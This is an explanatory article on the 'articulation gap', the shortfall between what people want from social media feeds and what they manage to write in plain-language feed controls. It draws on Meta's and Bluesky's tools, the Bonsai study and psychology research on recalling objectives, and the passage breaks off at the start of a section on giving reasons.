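# The Articulation Gap in Recommender Systems: Why Written Feed Preferences Fall Short of What People Want

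## What it means to tell a feed what you want

A recommender system is software that selects and ranks items for a particular person from a collection too large for anyone to look through. The most familiar example is the social media feed, the scrolling list of posts and videos on the main screen of Facebook, Instagram, X or Threads (a text-based network owned by Meta, which also owns Facebook and Instagram). For most of their history, people steered these feeds mainly by following accounts, tapping, watching and liking, and the software inferred their preferences from those actions. In 2025 and 2026, Meta's platforms added a more direct way for people to steer their feeds, by typing what they want to see in plain words. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems that process and produce ordinary text, make this possible.

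When people type what they want from a feed, they often leave out things they care about. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) named this shortfall the articulation gap. How much harm it does depends on how the system uses the typed words to assemble the feed.

### From a pool of posts to a ranked feed

Every feed starts from an inventory, the pool of posts that could appear in it. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, a public description that the company updated in June 2026, describes the inventory for recommended posts on Facebook as a portion of the site's public content, excluding anything that breaks Meta's rules. Meta has elsewhere put the number of possible posts at tens of billions.

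No software can evaluate that many posts one by one before a screen loads. Large systems therefore begin with retrieval, a fast, rough search that narrows the pool to a shortlist, typically of hundreds or thousands of posts. Much of this search relies on similarity. The system stores each post as an embedding, a list of numbers that acts like a position on a map, with similar posts close together. It then looks for posts near those the person has watched or liked before.

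Next comes a score for each candidate. Machine learning models predict what the person will do on seeing the post. Meta's list of predictions for Facebook includes how long the person will look at it, whether they will like it, share it or take a screenshot, and whether they will click the "X" that hides it. Each prediction draws on records of past behaviour. The one for likes, for instance, uses the number of likes the person gave to posts on the same topic in the last 30 days. The system then combines the predictions, commonly as a weighted sum. With invented weights, a simple version might look like this:

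score = 1 × P(like) + 10 × P(share) + 0.01 × expected seconds of viewing − 20 × P(hide)

Here P means the predicted probability. Suppose one candidate is a notice about a town council meeting, with a 4% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a share, five expected seconds of viewing and a 0.5% chance that the person hides it. Its score is 0.09. Another is a video of a car crash, with a 3% chance of a like, a 2% chance of a share, 40 expected seconds of viewing and a 1% chance that the person hides it. Its score is 0.43. Finally, the system sorts the candidates by score, so the video goes above the notice, even though the person is more likely to press "like" on the notice and twice as likely to hide the video.

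This is engagement ranking, which orders posts by how strongly the system expects people to interact with them. X works this way too. The company released the code of its main feed in January 2026, and PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* notes that engagement predictions determine what the feed distributes. No term in such a sum represents what the person would say they want. To affect the feed, a written wish has to change which candidates the system retrieves, add a term to the score, or replace the score.

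Engagement became the default partly because the data are plentiful. Meta (2022) observed that likes and interactions generate billions of examples, while its "Show more" and "Show less" buttons gave it far fewer data points to train on. Users also provide engagement data without extra effort.

The companies also took a lesson from Facebook's introduction of its News Feed in 2006. Users protested and asked the company to abolish it. Facebook apologised, added some controls and kept the feed, which people went on to use heavily. Stratechery presents this as a case in which the company correctly saw that users' actions contradicted their words. Heavy use shows that people found the feed worth opening, but it is weaker evidence that they approved of how Facebook chose what to show them.

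A third cause was a change in what feeds contain. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, described it in a June 2026 essay reproduced in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm*. As people moved personal moments into stories and private messages, there were no longer enough posts from friends to fill a feed, so platforms added posts from accounts the user didn't follow. YouTube made the switch in 2016, Instagram gradually from 2020, and X and Threads in 2023. Following an account had been a person's main tool for shaping the feed, and Mosseri writes that it "quietly stopped working". The system kept learning from taps and watch time, but users had little means of telling it what they wanted.

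The companies have long admitted that users' behaviour doesn't fully show what they want. Frantz (2015) wrote for Facebook in *Updated Controls for News Feed* that only the user truly knows what is most meaningful to them. Mosseri, who spoke for News Feed at the time, told Time for its article *Facebook Just Gave You More Control Over Your News Feed* that looking at what people do, like and comment on "wasn't enough". In January 2026, Engineering at Meta described a survey that asks Facebook users about their true interests. The company uses the responses to improve video recommendations beyond likes and watch time.

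### Stated, revealed and reflective preferences

A woman in northeast Ohio might tell a feed that she wants "news about my community". This is a stated preference, meaning what a person says they want when asked.

Her revealed preference is what a system infers she wants from her clicks, watch time, likes and other behaviour. Suppose she scrolls past the council notice and watches the crash video to the end, several evenings in a row. The system has good evidence that crash videos hold her attention, and a ranking built on that evidence will show her more of them.

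Now suppose she moved to the area last year, hopes to get to know people, and plans to vote in the next local election. Someone shows her the range of posts a local feed could hold and gives her time to think about what she wants it for. She might settle on council decisions, road works, new shops and public events, and crashes only when they close a road. That would be her reflective preference, meaning what a person would want after considering their goals, values and the available content.

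We can't assume that any one of these is her real preference. People sometimes state wishes because they sound respectable. She may enjoy the crash videos and would defend that enjoyment if asked. Reflective preferences are appealing because a person has thought about them, but nobody can read them from a log file, and philosophers disagree about how much reflection, and under what conditions, gives a preference authority. A feed can match one of the three and miss the others. A written control acts on the stated preference, so it inherits any flaws in that preference.

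### The articulation gap, and two failures that resemble it

A description is the text in which a user says what a feed should show, favour or avoid. The articulation gap is the difference between what a person wants from a feed and what they manage to write down when asked. Popowski and colleagues at Stanford University say the gap arises because people struggle to anticipate the choices that will decide whether they like a custom feed. Someone who asks for news may not think to mention whether they want objective framing, and someone who asks for light humour may have firm views on sarcasm but never bring them up.

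The Ohio example comes from their study. A participant wrote that they wanted posts to inform them about current events and what was happening in "my community". In response to an LLM's question about which city or region they meant, the participant specified northeast Ohio. The revised description named the region, prioritized local weather, the local economy, new businesses, road work and community events, and included state or national items only if they had a clear local impact. The system built a feed from each description, and the participant saw the two side by side. The feed built from the original description had more politics and more irrelevant weather alerts, and the participant found many more relevant items in the feed built from the revised one. The participant had not noticed that their original description left out where they lived.

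A bad post can reach a feed for other reasons. Suppose the woman in Ohio writes "news from northeast Ohio, no car crashes", and means it, but then watches every crash video that still appears in her feed. Her description is complete, but her stated preference conflicts with her revealed preference, and adding detail to the description will not resolve that conflict.

The system may also misread or ignore a clear instruction, a fault in the software that users should not have to fix by rewording what they wrote. When Popowski and colleagues were building their own software, they first used a single prompt to have an LLM judge both whether a post belonged in the feed and how good it was. The model gave high ratings to posts on topics the user had ruled out, because those posts satisfied the user's other wishes. The researchers solved this by separating the two judgments, so that a broad relevance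 filter first removes unsuitable posts and only the remaining ones receive a quality rating.

These cases look the same from the outside because an observer sees only an unwanted post. One way to separate them is to show the person the post next to their own description. If they say "I should have mentioned that", the cause is the articulation gap. If they say "but I did mention that", the system is at fault. If they admit that they ruled such posts out but open them anyway, neither better wording nor a better reading of it will solve the problem. Real cases can be mixed. "No politics" is a clear instruction until a post about a school budget arrives, and then the wording and the system's reading of it may both be partly at fault.

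Popowski and colleagues go further and call the gap a major bottleneck, using it to explain why custom feeds are not more common when the technology to build them exists. In their experiment, people on balance preferred feeds built after an interview to feeds built from their own unaided descriptions, which is good evidence that the gap exists. The experiment is less direct evidence about why most people never build a feed, since everyone in it was paid to build one.

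### What the platforms let people write

The articulation gap now concerns anyone with access to the new controls on Meta's platforms, though until recently it would have mattered only to a few enthusiasts.

Facebook introduced the newest version in October 2026, when it added a chatbot prompt to a tool named Your Algorithm (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*). The tool lists topics that the system infers the user is interested in. Users can add and remove topics, or tell the chatbot in their own words what they like, and the changes apply at once to both the main feed and Reels, the short-video section. Facebook also began asking some users who mark a post "Interested" or "Not interested" follow-up questions about what they liked or disliked.

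Written preferences supplement behavioural signals rather than replace them, according to Postoria's *Facebook's Your Algorithm* (2026), a guide for brands. The guide adds that Meta's launch announcement gave no public formula for how much a written preference counts. Meta explained in November that a newly added interest receives extra weight for a limited period, as Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*. What the user does after adding an interest presumably determines much of its remaining influence.

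Instagram has a tool of the same name. It began as a test on Reels in October 2025 and reached the Explore page in April 2026 and the main feed in June. Here too, the user edits a list of topics that the system has filled in from past activity. In the essay on Civic Tech Field Guide, Mosseri wrote that Instagram was still working on support for requests about people, moods and types of content. In the headline of *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*, Bell (2026) pointed out the most conspicuous omission, which is that users cannot ask for more posts from the accounts they follow.

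With the Dear Algo feature on Threads, users write "Dear Algo" in a post, followed by what they want to see more or less of, and their feed adjusts for three days. The post must be public, and other users can repost it to apply the same preferences to their own feeds. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) presents it as a tool for passing moods, such as wanting more posts during a live basketball game or fewer about a television series one has yet to watch. It launched in February 2026 in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand. According to TBPN Digest's *Connor Hayes on Threads Dear Algo feature* (2026), a summary of an interview with the head of Threads, users get a rejection message if the platform has too little of the content they ask for, and Threads blocks requests for clearly harmful material.

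Other settings cover some of the preferences that these tools do not accept. Meta's *User Control* lists a feed of posts from followed accounts, newest first, a "Hidden Words" filter that removes posts containing chosen words or emojis, and custom feeds on Threads for selected topics or people. To use these options, a person must know that they exist and split one preference across several menus.

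The woman in Ohio would have different options on each platform. On Instagram she could add "local news" or the name of her town as a topic, but she couldn't easily add conditions like "only if it affects us" or "without the alarm" to a topic list. On Threads she could write the whole sentence, but she would have to do it in public and repeat it every three days. Facebook comes closest to letting her say all of it privately and in her own words. Even there, the software would have to work out what "my community" means, and her history of watching crash videos would still affect her feed.

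It is unclear whether many people will use the control. A June 2026 article from Social Media Today predicted that Instagram users would ignore it because people want convenience and expect an app to learn from what they do. The article gave no usage figures, so its prediction is an informed guess. Low use would also be hard to interpret, because people might not want the control, or they might try it once, write something vague, see little improvement and give up.

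Outsiders can do little to settle such questions inside Meta's apps, and much of the research takes place instead on Bluesky, a social network that lets outside developers build feeds and share them with other users. Popowski and colleagues count tens of thousands of custom feeds there, some with tens of thousands of users, and name two tools for building them, Skyfeed and Graze. The researchers Jonathan Stray and Renée DiResta introduced a newer tool, MySky, in September 2026. DiResta and Kramer (2026) explain in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* that MySky lets anyone with a Bluesky account see how their own feed works and change it.

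This openness lets researchers isolate the effect of a description. Popowski and colleagues' system ranks Bluesky posts by the user's description alone. It ignores likes, how recent a post is and who wrote it, so nothing makes up for an omission in the description. Facebook combines the description with many other signals, so researchers can't isolate its effect in the same way, and how well it is written probably matters less.

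## Why people leave out things that matter to them

People sometimes leave out a preference they already have and would recognise on sight, because they don't think of it in front of an empty text box. For example, the study participant who asked for news about "my community" hadn't thought of northeast Ohio while writing, but could name it as soon as the LLM asked.

Psychologists distinguish recall, producing something from memory, from recognition, judging something already in view. Recognition is usually easier, so most people can pick an old classmate's name out of a list more readily than they can come up with it. Writing a description of a feed requires recall, while scrolling through the feed is closer to recognition because each post can remind the reader of something they like or dislike. Someone can therefore write a description in good faith and object to the resulting feed within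 seconds.

### Objectives that people recognise but do not recall

The best measurements of such omissions come from research on decisions, not from feeds. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) tested whether people can list their own objectives for a decision, meaning what they hope to achieve by making it. Participants first wrote down every objective that mattered to them. They then read the researchers' master list of about 30 possible objectives and ticked the ones that applied to them. Finally, they marked each ticked item that meant the same as something they had written. Any ticked item left unmarked was an objective that the person had recognised but not recalled.

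In Study 1, MBA students imagined that they were choosing a business school, a decision they had all made recently. The 62 who completed the task correctly wrote down an average of 7.4 objectives and ticked 13.6 of the 28 on the master list. Of the ticked objectives, 6.0 matched something they had written and 7.6 did not. (The first figure is lower than 7.4 partly because some of the written objectives had no counterpart on the master list.)

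To find out whether the forgotten objectives mattered, the researchers also asked participants to rank their ten most important ones. On average, participants had left four of the ten off their own lists. About 71% had missed at least one of their top five, and 10% had missed the one they ranked first. Still, the average participant had recalled more than three of their top five.

The ranking in Study 1 came straight after the matching, which could have distorted it. Participants might have favoured their own objectives to look competent, or the new ones because the exercise had just drawn attention to them. In Study 2, Bond and colleagues waited about a week before asking executive MBA students to rank the ten objectives they had picked as most important. By then the students were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. The omissions looked worse than in Study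 1. Among the 70 participants with usable data, 35% had failed to recall the objective they now ranked first, and 79% had missed at least one of their top five. Recalled objectives had an average rank of 5.1 and recognised ones 5.8, where 1 is the most important.

Study 3 gave people more time. In a 1772 letter, Benjamin Franklin observed that the reasons for and against a hard choice come to mind at different times, and he recommended adding to the list over several days. The researchers similarly gave 28 MBA students who were looking for a summer internship a week to think about their objectives. They told the students to return to the question several times, encouraged them to consult other people and reminded them halfway through. The students still recalled, on average, only 6.8 of the 14.8 objectives they later ticked. On a scale from 1 to 9, they rated the importance of the recalled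 objectives at 7.4 on average, and that of the ones they had not recalled at 6.8.

### Low effort and suggestive lists

Participants may have left things out because they wanted to finish. Bond and colleagues reply that the people with the shortest lists should then have recognised the most new objectives. In Study 1, the correlation between the number of objectives people listed and the number of new ones they recognised was 0.18, statistically indistinguishable from zero. This reply is weaker than it looks, because people who care about more things will both list and recognise more, which could hide the effect of laziness. Study 3 provides better evidence because students had a week to think, although nobody can be sure how they used it.

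Participants were not simply approving whatever they read, though the master list may have made some objectives seem relevant. Ticking an item takes little effort, and one like "allows me to meet interesting people" is hard to reject. To check for indiscriminate approval, the researchers added a bogus objective, "allows me to mentor other employees", to the final rating task of Study 3. No participant had mentioned it, and it was not on the master list. It received an average rating of 2.9, while another objective, which only five participants had ticked, received 4.7. Both ratings were well below the 6.8 for recognised objectives.

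Some of them may nonetheless have formed a preference while reading the list, rather than recognising one they already had. How readily people tick objectives also seems to vary. In a later experiment by the same researchers, another group of students faced the same decision with another list of 28 objectives and ticked an average of 18.0, compared with 13.6 in the earlier group. The finding that people omit about half of their objectives is therefore a rough estimate that depends on the list and on who reads it. The rankings are more convincing, because people cannot rank every objective first.

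One source of error, by contrast, lowered the count of forgotten objectives. Participants decided for themselves what counted as a match, and some were lenient. One matched "provides an enjoyable environment" to "helps me make good networking contacts".

Bond and colleagues also describe a business case from the 1990s, when Keeney helped Seagate Software, a new company assembled from about a dozen acquired firms, define its objectives. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, asked about customers, shareholders and society, and then sent each a written list to extend. The combined list contained 39 specific objectives. The average executive had named 14 of them, or 36%, and only one had named more than half. The managers agreed as a group that the full list described what the company wanted, but this is a looser standard than each person ticking the objectives they hold. An executive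 might accept a colleague's point about employee benefits without ever having had that objective, so the 36% is a poorer measure of forgetting than the student figures.

The researchers acknowledge that these findings don't show that people with incomplete lists make worse decisions. A student who forgets to write "near my family" may still notice the distance when looking at a map. But software that ranks posts only by a written description can't account for preferences the user forgot to include.

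### Thinking too narrowly or not for long enough

In a second paper, *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) looked for causes and remedies. They proposed that people think too narrowly, staying within one group of related objectives, and too shallowly, stopping before they have exhausted even that group.

The task in their preliminary survey is more like choosing a feed than anything in the earlier paper. The researchers asked 94 students to imagine buying a poster for their room from a website that sells thousands of them. After listing their objectives, the students read 36 possible ones, such as "lifts my mood" and "reflects my sense of taste", and ticked those that applied. The researchers then asked why they had missed so many. Of the 84 who answered, only six said their original list was complete. Among the rest, 49% gave reasons that the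 researchers classed as narrow thinking and 36% gave reasons classed as shallow thinking. Another 6% said they couldn't put their objectives into words, which is a different problem from forgetting. These percentages are based on the students' own explanations, given after the question had told them that such lapses were common.

The researchers also reanalyzed their 2008 data, sorting each master list into four categories, which for internships included professional skills and psychological benefits. If people think narrowly, they should recall many objectives from one category and neglect another. In the business-school data, people recalled an average of 2.60 objectives from their best-covered category and 0.58 from their worst-covered one. If categories made no difference, the expected averages would be 1.84 and 1.36. Bond and colleagues took this as a strong sign of narrow thinking.

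The comparison is flawed, though, because the researchers ranked each person's categories by how many objectives they counted in each, and some categories will contain more than others by chance alone. Suppose someone ticks 14 objectives, spread almost evenly over four categories, and has recalled six of them at random. On average, the fullest category will contain about 2.5 of the six and the emptiest about 0.6. These numbers are very close to the observed ones, so the analysis gives little support to the idea of narrow thinking.

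Experiments can provide better evidence because they can change one thing at a time. In the first experiment, 20 doctoral students listed an average of 7.25 objectives for choosing a dissertation topic. They then received a page with headings such as "personal objectives after graduating" and added an average of 4.5 more, which they later rated almost as important as the originals. But every student had both the headings and a second attempt, so either could explain the additions.

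The second experiment gave 158 new MBA students only one attempt, using one of three versions of the same page. On average, students with blank lines listed 9.2 objectives, and students with category headings listed 12.7. Yet both groups recognised an average of 7.9 objectives on the master list that they had missed. The headings apparently led students to write in finer detail without covering a wider range of objectives.

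A third group received four sample objectives to start them off, but later recognised an average of 10.8 objectives they had missed, about three more than the students who had no help. All four samples concerned academic quality or reputation ("school ranking" was one), which may have kept the students thinking about those topics. Memory researchers call this effect part-list cueing, in which seeing some items from a list makes the others harder to recall.

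The pre-filled topic list in Instagram's Your Algorithm makes it easy to correct a wrong topic. If part-list cueing works the same way there, the list may also make people less likely to think of a preference about tone, or of a topic unlike those listed. This is a guess based on an experiment on business schools, and it would be easy to test.

The largest of the experiments tested ways to get people to list more objectives. After 295 MBA students had listed an average of 6.39 objectives for an internship, Bond and colleagues gave each student one of six follow-up requests. In five of these, they first told the students that people typically list fewer than half of their significant objectives at the first attempt, and that most can add more with little extra effort.

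| Follow-up request | Objectives added, on average | Share of people who added any |
|---|---|---|
| Review your list and add anything you missed | 0.55 | 20% |
| Message, then "add any" | 2.77 | 88% |
| Message, then "add at least three" | 3.08 | 87% |
| Message, then "add at least six" | 3.90 | 94% |
| Message, then "add at least nine" | 4.87 | 87% |
| Message, then "add any", with four category headings | 3.56 | 81% |

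Politely asking people to check their lists led to almost no additions. Telling them that their lists were probably half empty led to five times as many, and asking for a specific number led to even more. The category headings made no reliable difference once people had read the message. The students rated their additions about as highly as their original objectives (7.23 against 7.28), so they do not seem to have padded their lists with trivia. The researchers did not report how many objectives people still missed, and the previous experiment had shown that a longer list can be just as incomplete.

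People could evidently have thought of many of the missing objectives, but they stopped because they thought they were done. Bond and colleagues describe a similar result from an older experiment by the psychologist Endel Tulving. Two groups learned a list of 36 words. One group reread the list after each attempt to recall it, and the other reread it only after getting stuck three times. Both learned the list in roughly the same time, because repeated attempts brought back words that had seemed forgotten.

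These results fit a study in which Popowski and colleagues gave some participants written reminders to consider a feed's purpose, its topics and the content to avoid. Many of these participants barely changed their descriptions. The reminders listed what to think about but did not mention that a first attempt was likely to be incomplete. We don't yet know whether a blunt warning about this would work better for feeds, but it would be easy to test.

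### Explanations borrowed from other fields

Popowski and colleagues explain the articulation gap with several older ideas from psychology and design. Their experiment compared ways of producing a description and was not designed to test these ideas separately, so each applies to feeds by analogy, some more closely than others.

People tend to overestimate how well they understand something until they have to explain it. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of the illusion, describes their method. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale of understanding and rated how well they understood how 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener, work. They then wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of the items, answered a question that required real understanding, read an expert's explanation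 and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell after they had tried to explain. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) reports that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion.

Applied to feeds, this idea means that someone can write "funny posts", feel that they have said what they mean, and learn that they were wrong only when they have to say which posts qualify. This would explain why the polite request failed in the internship experiment, because people who believe their list is complete have no reason to search further. It also suggests that a user's confidence in a description is a poor sign of its quality.

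The analogy is imperfect. Rozenblit and Keil found that people overestimated their understanding of causal mechanisms, such as how a zipper works, more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. The way a description sorts thousands of posts is much more like a mechanism than a sense of humour is, so the illusion probably applies better to what people think their description will do than to what they know about their own taste. To test this directly, researchers could ask users to rate how well their description captures what they want, explain how it applies to a handful of borderline posts, and then rate it again.

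The planning fallacy is further removed from feeds. The idea goes back to *Intuitive Prediction*, a technical report on forecasting by Kahneman and Tversky (1977), and it usually concerns time. *Backward planning*, a study of completion-time predictions, defines it as underestimating how long a task will take despite knowing that similar tasks have taken longer before. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) emphasised that people are pessimistic about predictions in general but optimistic about the task at hand. When forecasting, people concentrate on how the plan will unfold and set aside their experience of earlier plans.

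A person describing a feed may do something similar, picturing the posts they hope to see and not the ones that will spoil it. If so, people would describe what they want more fully than what they want to avoid. They would also omit dislikes they know about from years of scrolling, just as a student who has always finished essays late still expects to finish the next one on time. The prediction is plausible and specific, but most of the evidence behind it comes from people estimating completion times, which is a different task from describing a feed. People might also omit a dislike because they forgot it, not because they were optimistic.

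Design researchers use the term "design fixation" for becoming so attached to an early idea or a familiar example that one fails to explore alternatives. Popowski and colleagues apply it to the feeds people already know. Users mostly understand feeds in terms of engagement, topics, and the blocking of keywords or toxic content, so they tend to describe a new feed in the same terms. They name a broad topic but say little about what would make a post on it worth reading. The sample-objectives experiment, though not about design, offers some support because seeing a few examples made people miss more of what they cared about. Researchers could test fixation on feeds directly by showing some users example descriptions organised by topic and others examples organised by mood, then checking whether the users' own descriptions follow the examples.

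The account closest to a feed user's situation is about writing instructions for LLMs. In *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023) start from an older model of how people use machines, in which users have to work out which actions will carry out their intentions (the gulf of execution) and then interpret what the machine did (the gulf of evaluation). A chatbot removes much of the first difficulty because there are no menus to learn, but users still have to form an intention clear enough to be worth typing. Subramonyam and colleagues define the gulf of envisioning as the distance between a person's initial intentions and a prompt that anticipates how the model can produce a good result.

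Subramonyam and colleagues give the example of asking a model to write a speech. The prompt "Write a toast for Taylor" will get a generic toast. A better prompt says that Taylor is a best friend who is retiring, and that the speech should last about five minutes and be heartwarming with a humorous twist. They divide the difficulty of writing such a prompt into three gaps. The capability gap is not knowing how to turn a goal into a procedure. For instance, summarising two pages in one means deciding what to keep and what to drop, and a person who does it by hand makes those decisions along the way. The instruction gap is not knowing which words will make the model do what one has in mind. The intentionality gap is not having a clear idea of what the result should be like, which makes it hard to judge whether a given result is good.

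All three have counterparts in feeds. The woman in Ohio may never have worked out what separates a useful local story from a dull one, because she judges each post as she scrolls. She may not know whether an LLM will treat "without the alarm" as a request for a calm tone or a ban on bad news. And if she never decided what she wants the feed for, she can judge it only by whether the first few posts appeal to her.

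Subramonyam and colleagues also explain why people may reasonably leave things out. Working out a detailed intention in advance takes effort, and people weigh that effort against the likely improvement. For someone who needs only an adequate toast, a five-word prompt is a sensible choice. A person who types "more science" into a feed control may similarly be planning to see what comes back before saying more. The risk is that people who began with only a vague idea fixate on the first result. They may make small repairs to it and never consider a very different feed that they would have liked more.

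The gulf of envisioning is a theory based on earlier research and an analysis of existing interfaces. Subramonyam and Seifert, who helped develop it, have since proposed a cognitive model in *Envisioning*, based on records of people prompting generative AI. Those records are evidence about prompts in general, and a feed description differs from most prompts because it has to govern thousands of posts its author has never seen. Someone who asks an AI to write a toast, by contrast, can read and correct it before the party.

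The evidence that people leave out preferences is thus stronger than the evidence for any explanation of why they do. The interview study shows that people often prefer feeds built from fuller descriptions, and the business-school studies show that people forget objectives they consider important. No one seems to have tried the master-list procedure on feeds. Researchers could ask people to describe a feed, show them 30 possible preferences about sources, tone, place and unwanted content, and count the ones they tick but had not written. The count would measure the articulation gap, or at least the part of it due to forgetting.

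### What goes missing from a feed description

When people describe the feed they want, they tend to leave out what it should exclude, how broad it should be, its tone or purpose, and what matters most to them. Popowski and colleagues give examples of each omission but do not report how common each one is.

An unstated exclusion is something a person would remove on sight but did not think to rule out. The woman in Ohio, for example, asks for local news and gets advertisements for local car dealers. Participants in the interview study were glad to be rid of self-promotion and a post about a sick dog, which few people would think to ban in advance. People easily forget exclusions because they aren't picturing the unwanted posts when they write their preferences. They also dislike too many kinds of posts to list them all.

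Scope is the range of places, subjects or periods that a word should cover. "My community" could be a street, a town or a religious congregation, and "sports" could include a dozen games that the writer never watches. People often leave out this detail because it is too familiar to seem worth stating. They rarely have to think about where they live or which teams they follow, so they can easily forget that a reader needs to be told. A single question can usually fill the gap, because the answer is short and the person already knows it.

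Posts on the same topic can differ in tone and purpose. Two posts can report the same road closure, one with a map of the detour and the other with a rant about the mayor. Someone who only wants to get to work would choose the first, but "local traffic news" describes both. If people fixate on topics, as Popowski and colleagues suspect, they will most often leave out preferences about tone and purpose. Those preferences may also be harder to supply on request than a place name, since a person can know that a post irritates them without being able to say why.

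Unstated priorities are preferences about which wish should give way when a post or feed cannot satisfy all of them. Suppose the woman in Ohio wants posts that are local, calm and recent. On the night of a flood, the most recent local posts will not be calm. Her description includes all three wishes but doesn't determine what she should see. The interview system collected ratings of each wish as essential or merely preferred, but even these cannot express that recency matters more than calm during an emergency and less on an ordinary day. A master list would not expose this kind of omission either, because she could tick every item without choosing between them.

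## Wants that are hard to put into words or not yet formed

A checklist can remind someone of a forgotten preference, but it does little for preferences that are hard to describe or not yet formed. Someone who wants a feed that suits their sense of humour laughs at some posts and not at others, fairly reliably, but can't say what separates the two. Someone who took up pottery last week and wants to read about it has no opinion yet on glaze recipes or kiln failures, and will form one only by reading some posts.

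Someone who can't put a want into words and someone whose want hasn't formed yet will probably both write something vague, so their descriptions don't show which problem they have. Their reactions to posts might, because the first person should judge the same posts much the same way next month, while the second person's judgments are likely to shift as they find out what there is to like.

### What Bonsai users could and could not describe

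Both problems came up in *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2026), a study in which 15 people built Bluesky feeds by describing them. The system, also named Bonsai, works in four stages. In the planning stage, an LLM reads the description, suggests sources such as accounts, hashtags and search terms, and breaks the description into short wishes to include or limit certain posts. The user can edit all of this and mark each wish as strong or mild. In the sourcing stage, the software collects posts from the chosen sources, starting with up to 100 per source from the previous four days. In the curating stage, an LLM scores each post from 0 to 10 for fit with the wishes. Posts that fit a strong wish get 8 to 10, posts about things the user never mentioned get 3 or 4, and posts the user banned get 0 and are removed. The ranking stage orders the rest by score, recency and popularity,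 and the user chooses how much each counts.

Participants built their first feed while thinking aloud in a 45-minute interview. They then used Bonsai for a median of 11 days in the summer of 2025 before a second interview. All but one were academics, and five already used custom feeds. People like this are used to defining things in writing, so their difficulties are better evidence of how other users would do than their successes are.

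Participants easily put many of their preferences into words. Of the 36 feeds they built, 20 combined two or more topics, 23 specified formats such as links to papers or code, 14 set limits on language or place, and 15 listed something to filter out or reduce. One participant asked for posts about making video games rather than playing them. Another kept researchers' posts about research but filtered out their posts about politics, which a mute button can't do. Some used jokes and cultural references as shorthand and relied on the LLM to infer what kind of post they meant.

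The system mostly followed users' written instructions. Seven annotators judged 420 posts from 14 randomly chosen feeds and rated 70% relevant, 16% not relevant and 7% as posts the system should have excluded. But the annotators compared the posts with those instructions, so their ratings can't show what the instructions left out.

Other wants were difficult to put into words, even for participants who seem to have had definite tastes. One found it hard to describe a feed "personalized to my specific humor". Another struggled to describe either the feeds they had or the ones they would prefer, and cited the US Supreme Court justice who said he couldn't define hard-core pornography but knew it when he saw it.

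A third participant kept seeing unwanted posts in which somebody recommends a tool. The posts weren't advertisements, and the participant had no clear definition of them. When editing the feed, the participant was "not really sure" what they were even seeing. They had not yet settled which posts the annoyance covered, so the problem was more than a lack of words. They might well have hesitated if asked to sort 20 borderline cases.

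Some participants knew what they wanted and could have said it in one sentence, but were reluctant to. One wanted to see less of a political conflict that was harming their mental health, but felt it was "wrong" to write this down when other people had to live through it. Another said that people already create echo chambers through what they click, but that it "feels bad" to write out the rules. Users of a feed that learns from behaviour can avoid this discomfort, because they can scroll past news of a war without declaring that they want less of it. The reluctance is presumably stronger when the request is public, as it is with Dear Algo on Threads.

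After the first interview, the participants fell into three groups. Four worked on improving their feeds and thought the effort worthwhile. One of them spent five extra minutes adding particular accounts to a college sports feed, which improved it a great deal. Five were satisfied with roughly what they got the first time. One of these said they wouldn't go back in just to exclude job posts, even though that dislike takes only two words to express. The remaining six found that their first feed fell short of their expectations, and either stopped using it or built a different one that worked better.

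Not all of those six had trouble putting what they wanted into words. One had asked for users who lived nearby and for new accounts followed by people they already followed. Both requests were clear, but Bonsai had no data on where people live and couldn't suggest accounts that way. That participant then built a feed about zines and print media and enjoyed it more. Another had tried to recreate the feed of accounts they followed and went back to the original. El Malki and colleagues suspect that people persisted if they had built feeds before or badly wanted a particular one, though with 15 participants they draw no quantitative conclusion.

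### From a vague need to a written request

Librarians have long dealt with people who ask for something other than what they need. Taylor's *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (1968) describes four levels that a question passes through before it reaches the library. A University of Western Ontario teaching page lists them as the visceral need, which is real but unexpressed; the conscious need, which the person can describe in their own head; the formalized need, which is a formal statement of the need; and the compromised need, which is the question as the person puts it to the system. In Taylor's words, quoted in INFLIBNET's textbook chapter *Models of Information Seeking Behavior*, the visceral need may be only a "vague sort of dissatisfaction", and the conscious need may come out as "an ambiguous and rambling statement".

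The levels apply fairly well to feeds. Suppose a man closes an app feeling irritable and doesn't know why. On the bus he thinks that everyone on there is shouting and that he used to see more about bicycles. If he wrote out what he wanted, he might ask for calm posts about cycling, without arguments. But the app's control accepts only topics, so he types "cycling". Most of what he wanted is lost at this last step because of the interface. Someone who can't describe what they find funny gets stuck much earlier, between the first level and the second.

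Taylor advised librarians not to take the compromised question at face value. In conversation, they should find out the subject, the person's motivation, something about the person, how the question relates to the way the library organises its files, and what sort of answer the person would accept. He offered the four levels as a way of thinking about this conversation, not as measured stages in the mind.

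In the early 1980s, the information scientist Nicholas Belkin and his colleagues argued that people look for information because they have noticed that something is missing from what they know, or doesn't fit. Belkin called this an anomalous state of knowledge. People in this state generally can't specify what would resolve it, because doing so would take the knowledge they lack. Belkin's group therefore thought it better to ask people to describe their problem than to ask them which documents they wanted. As Cole et al. (2005) explain, the group hoped to build systems that could satisfy a need without requiring the user to know or specify it.

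Belkin's idea fits the newcomer to pottery better than the person who can't put their sense of humour into words. The newcomer can't ask for posts about a technique they have never heard of, but they can say that their bowls keep cracking. The other person already recognises what they find funny when they see it, and no missing fact would help them describe it.

### When giving reasons makes things worse

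Some well-known experiments suggest that when people find a taste hard to put into words, asking them to try harder to explain why they like what they like can backfire.

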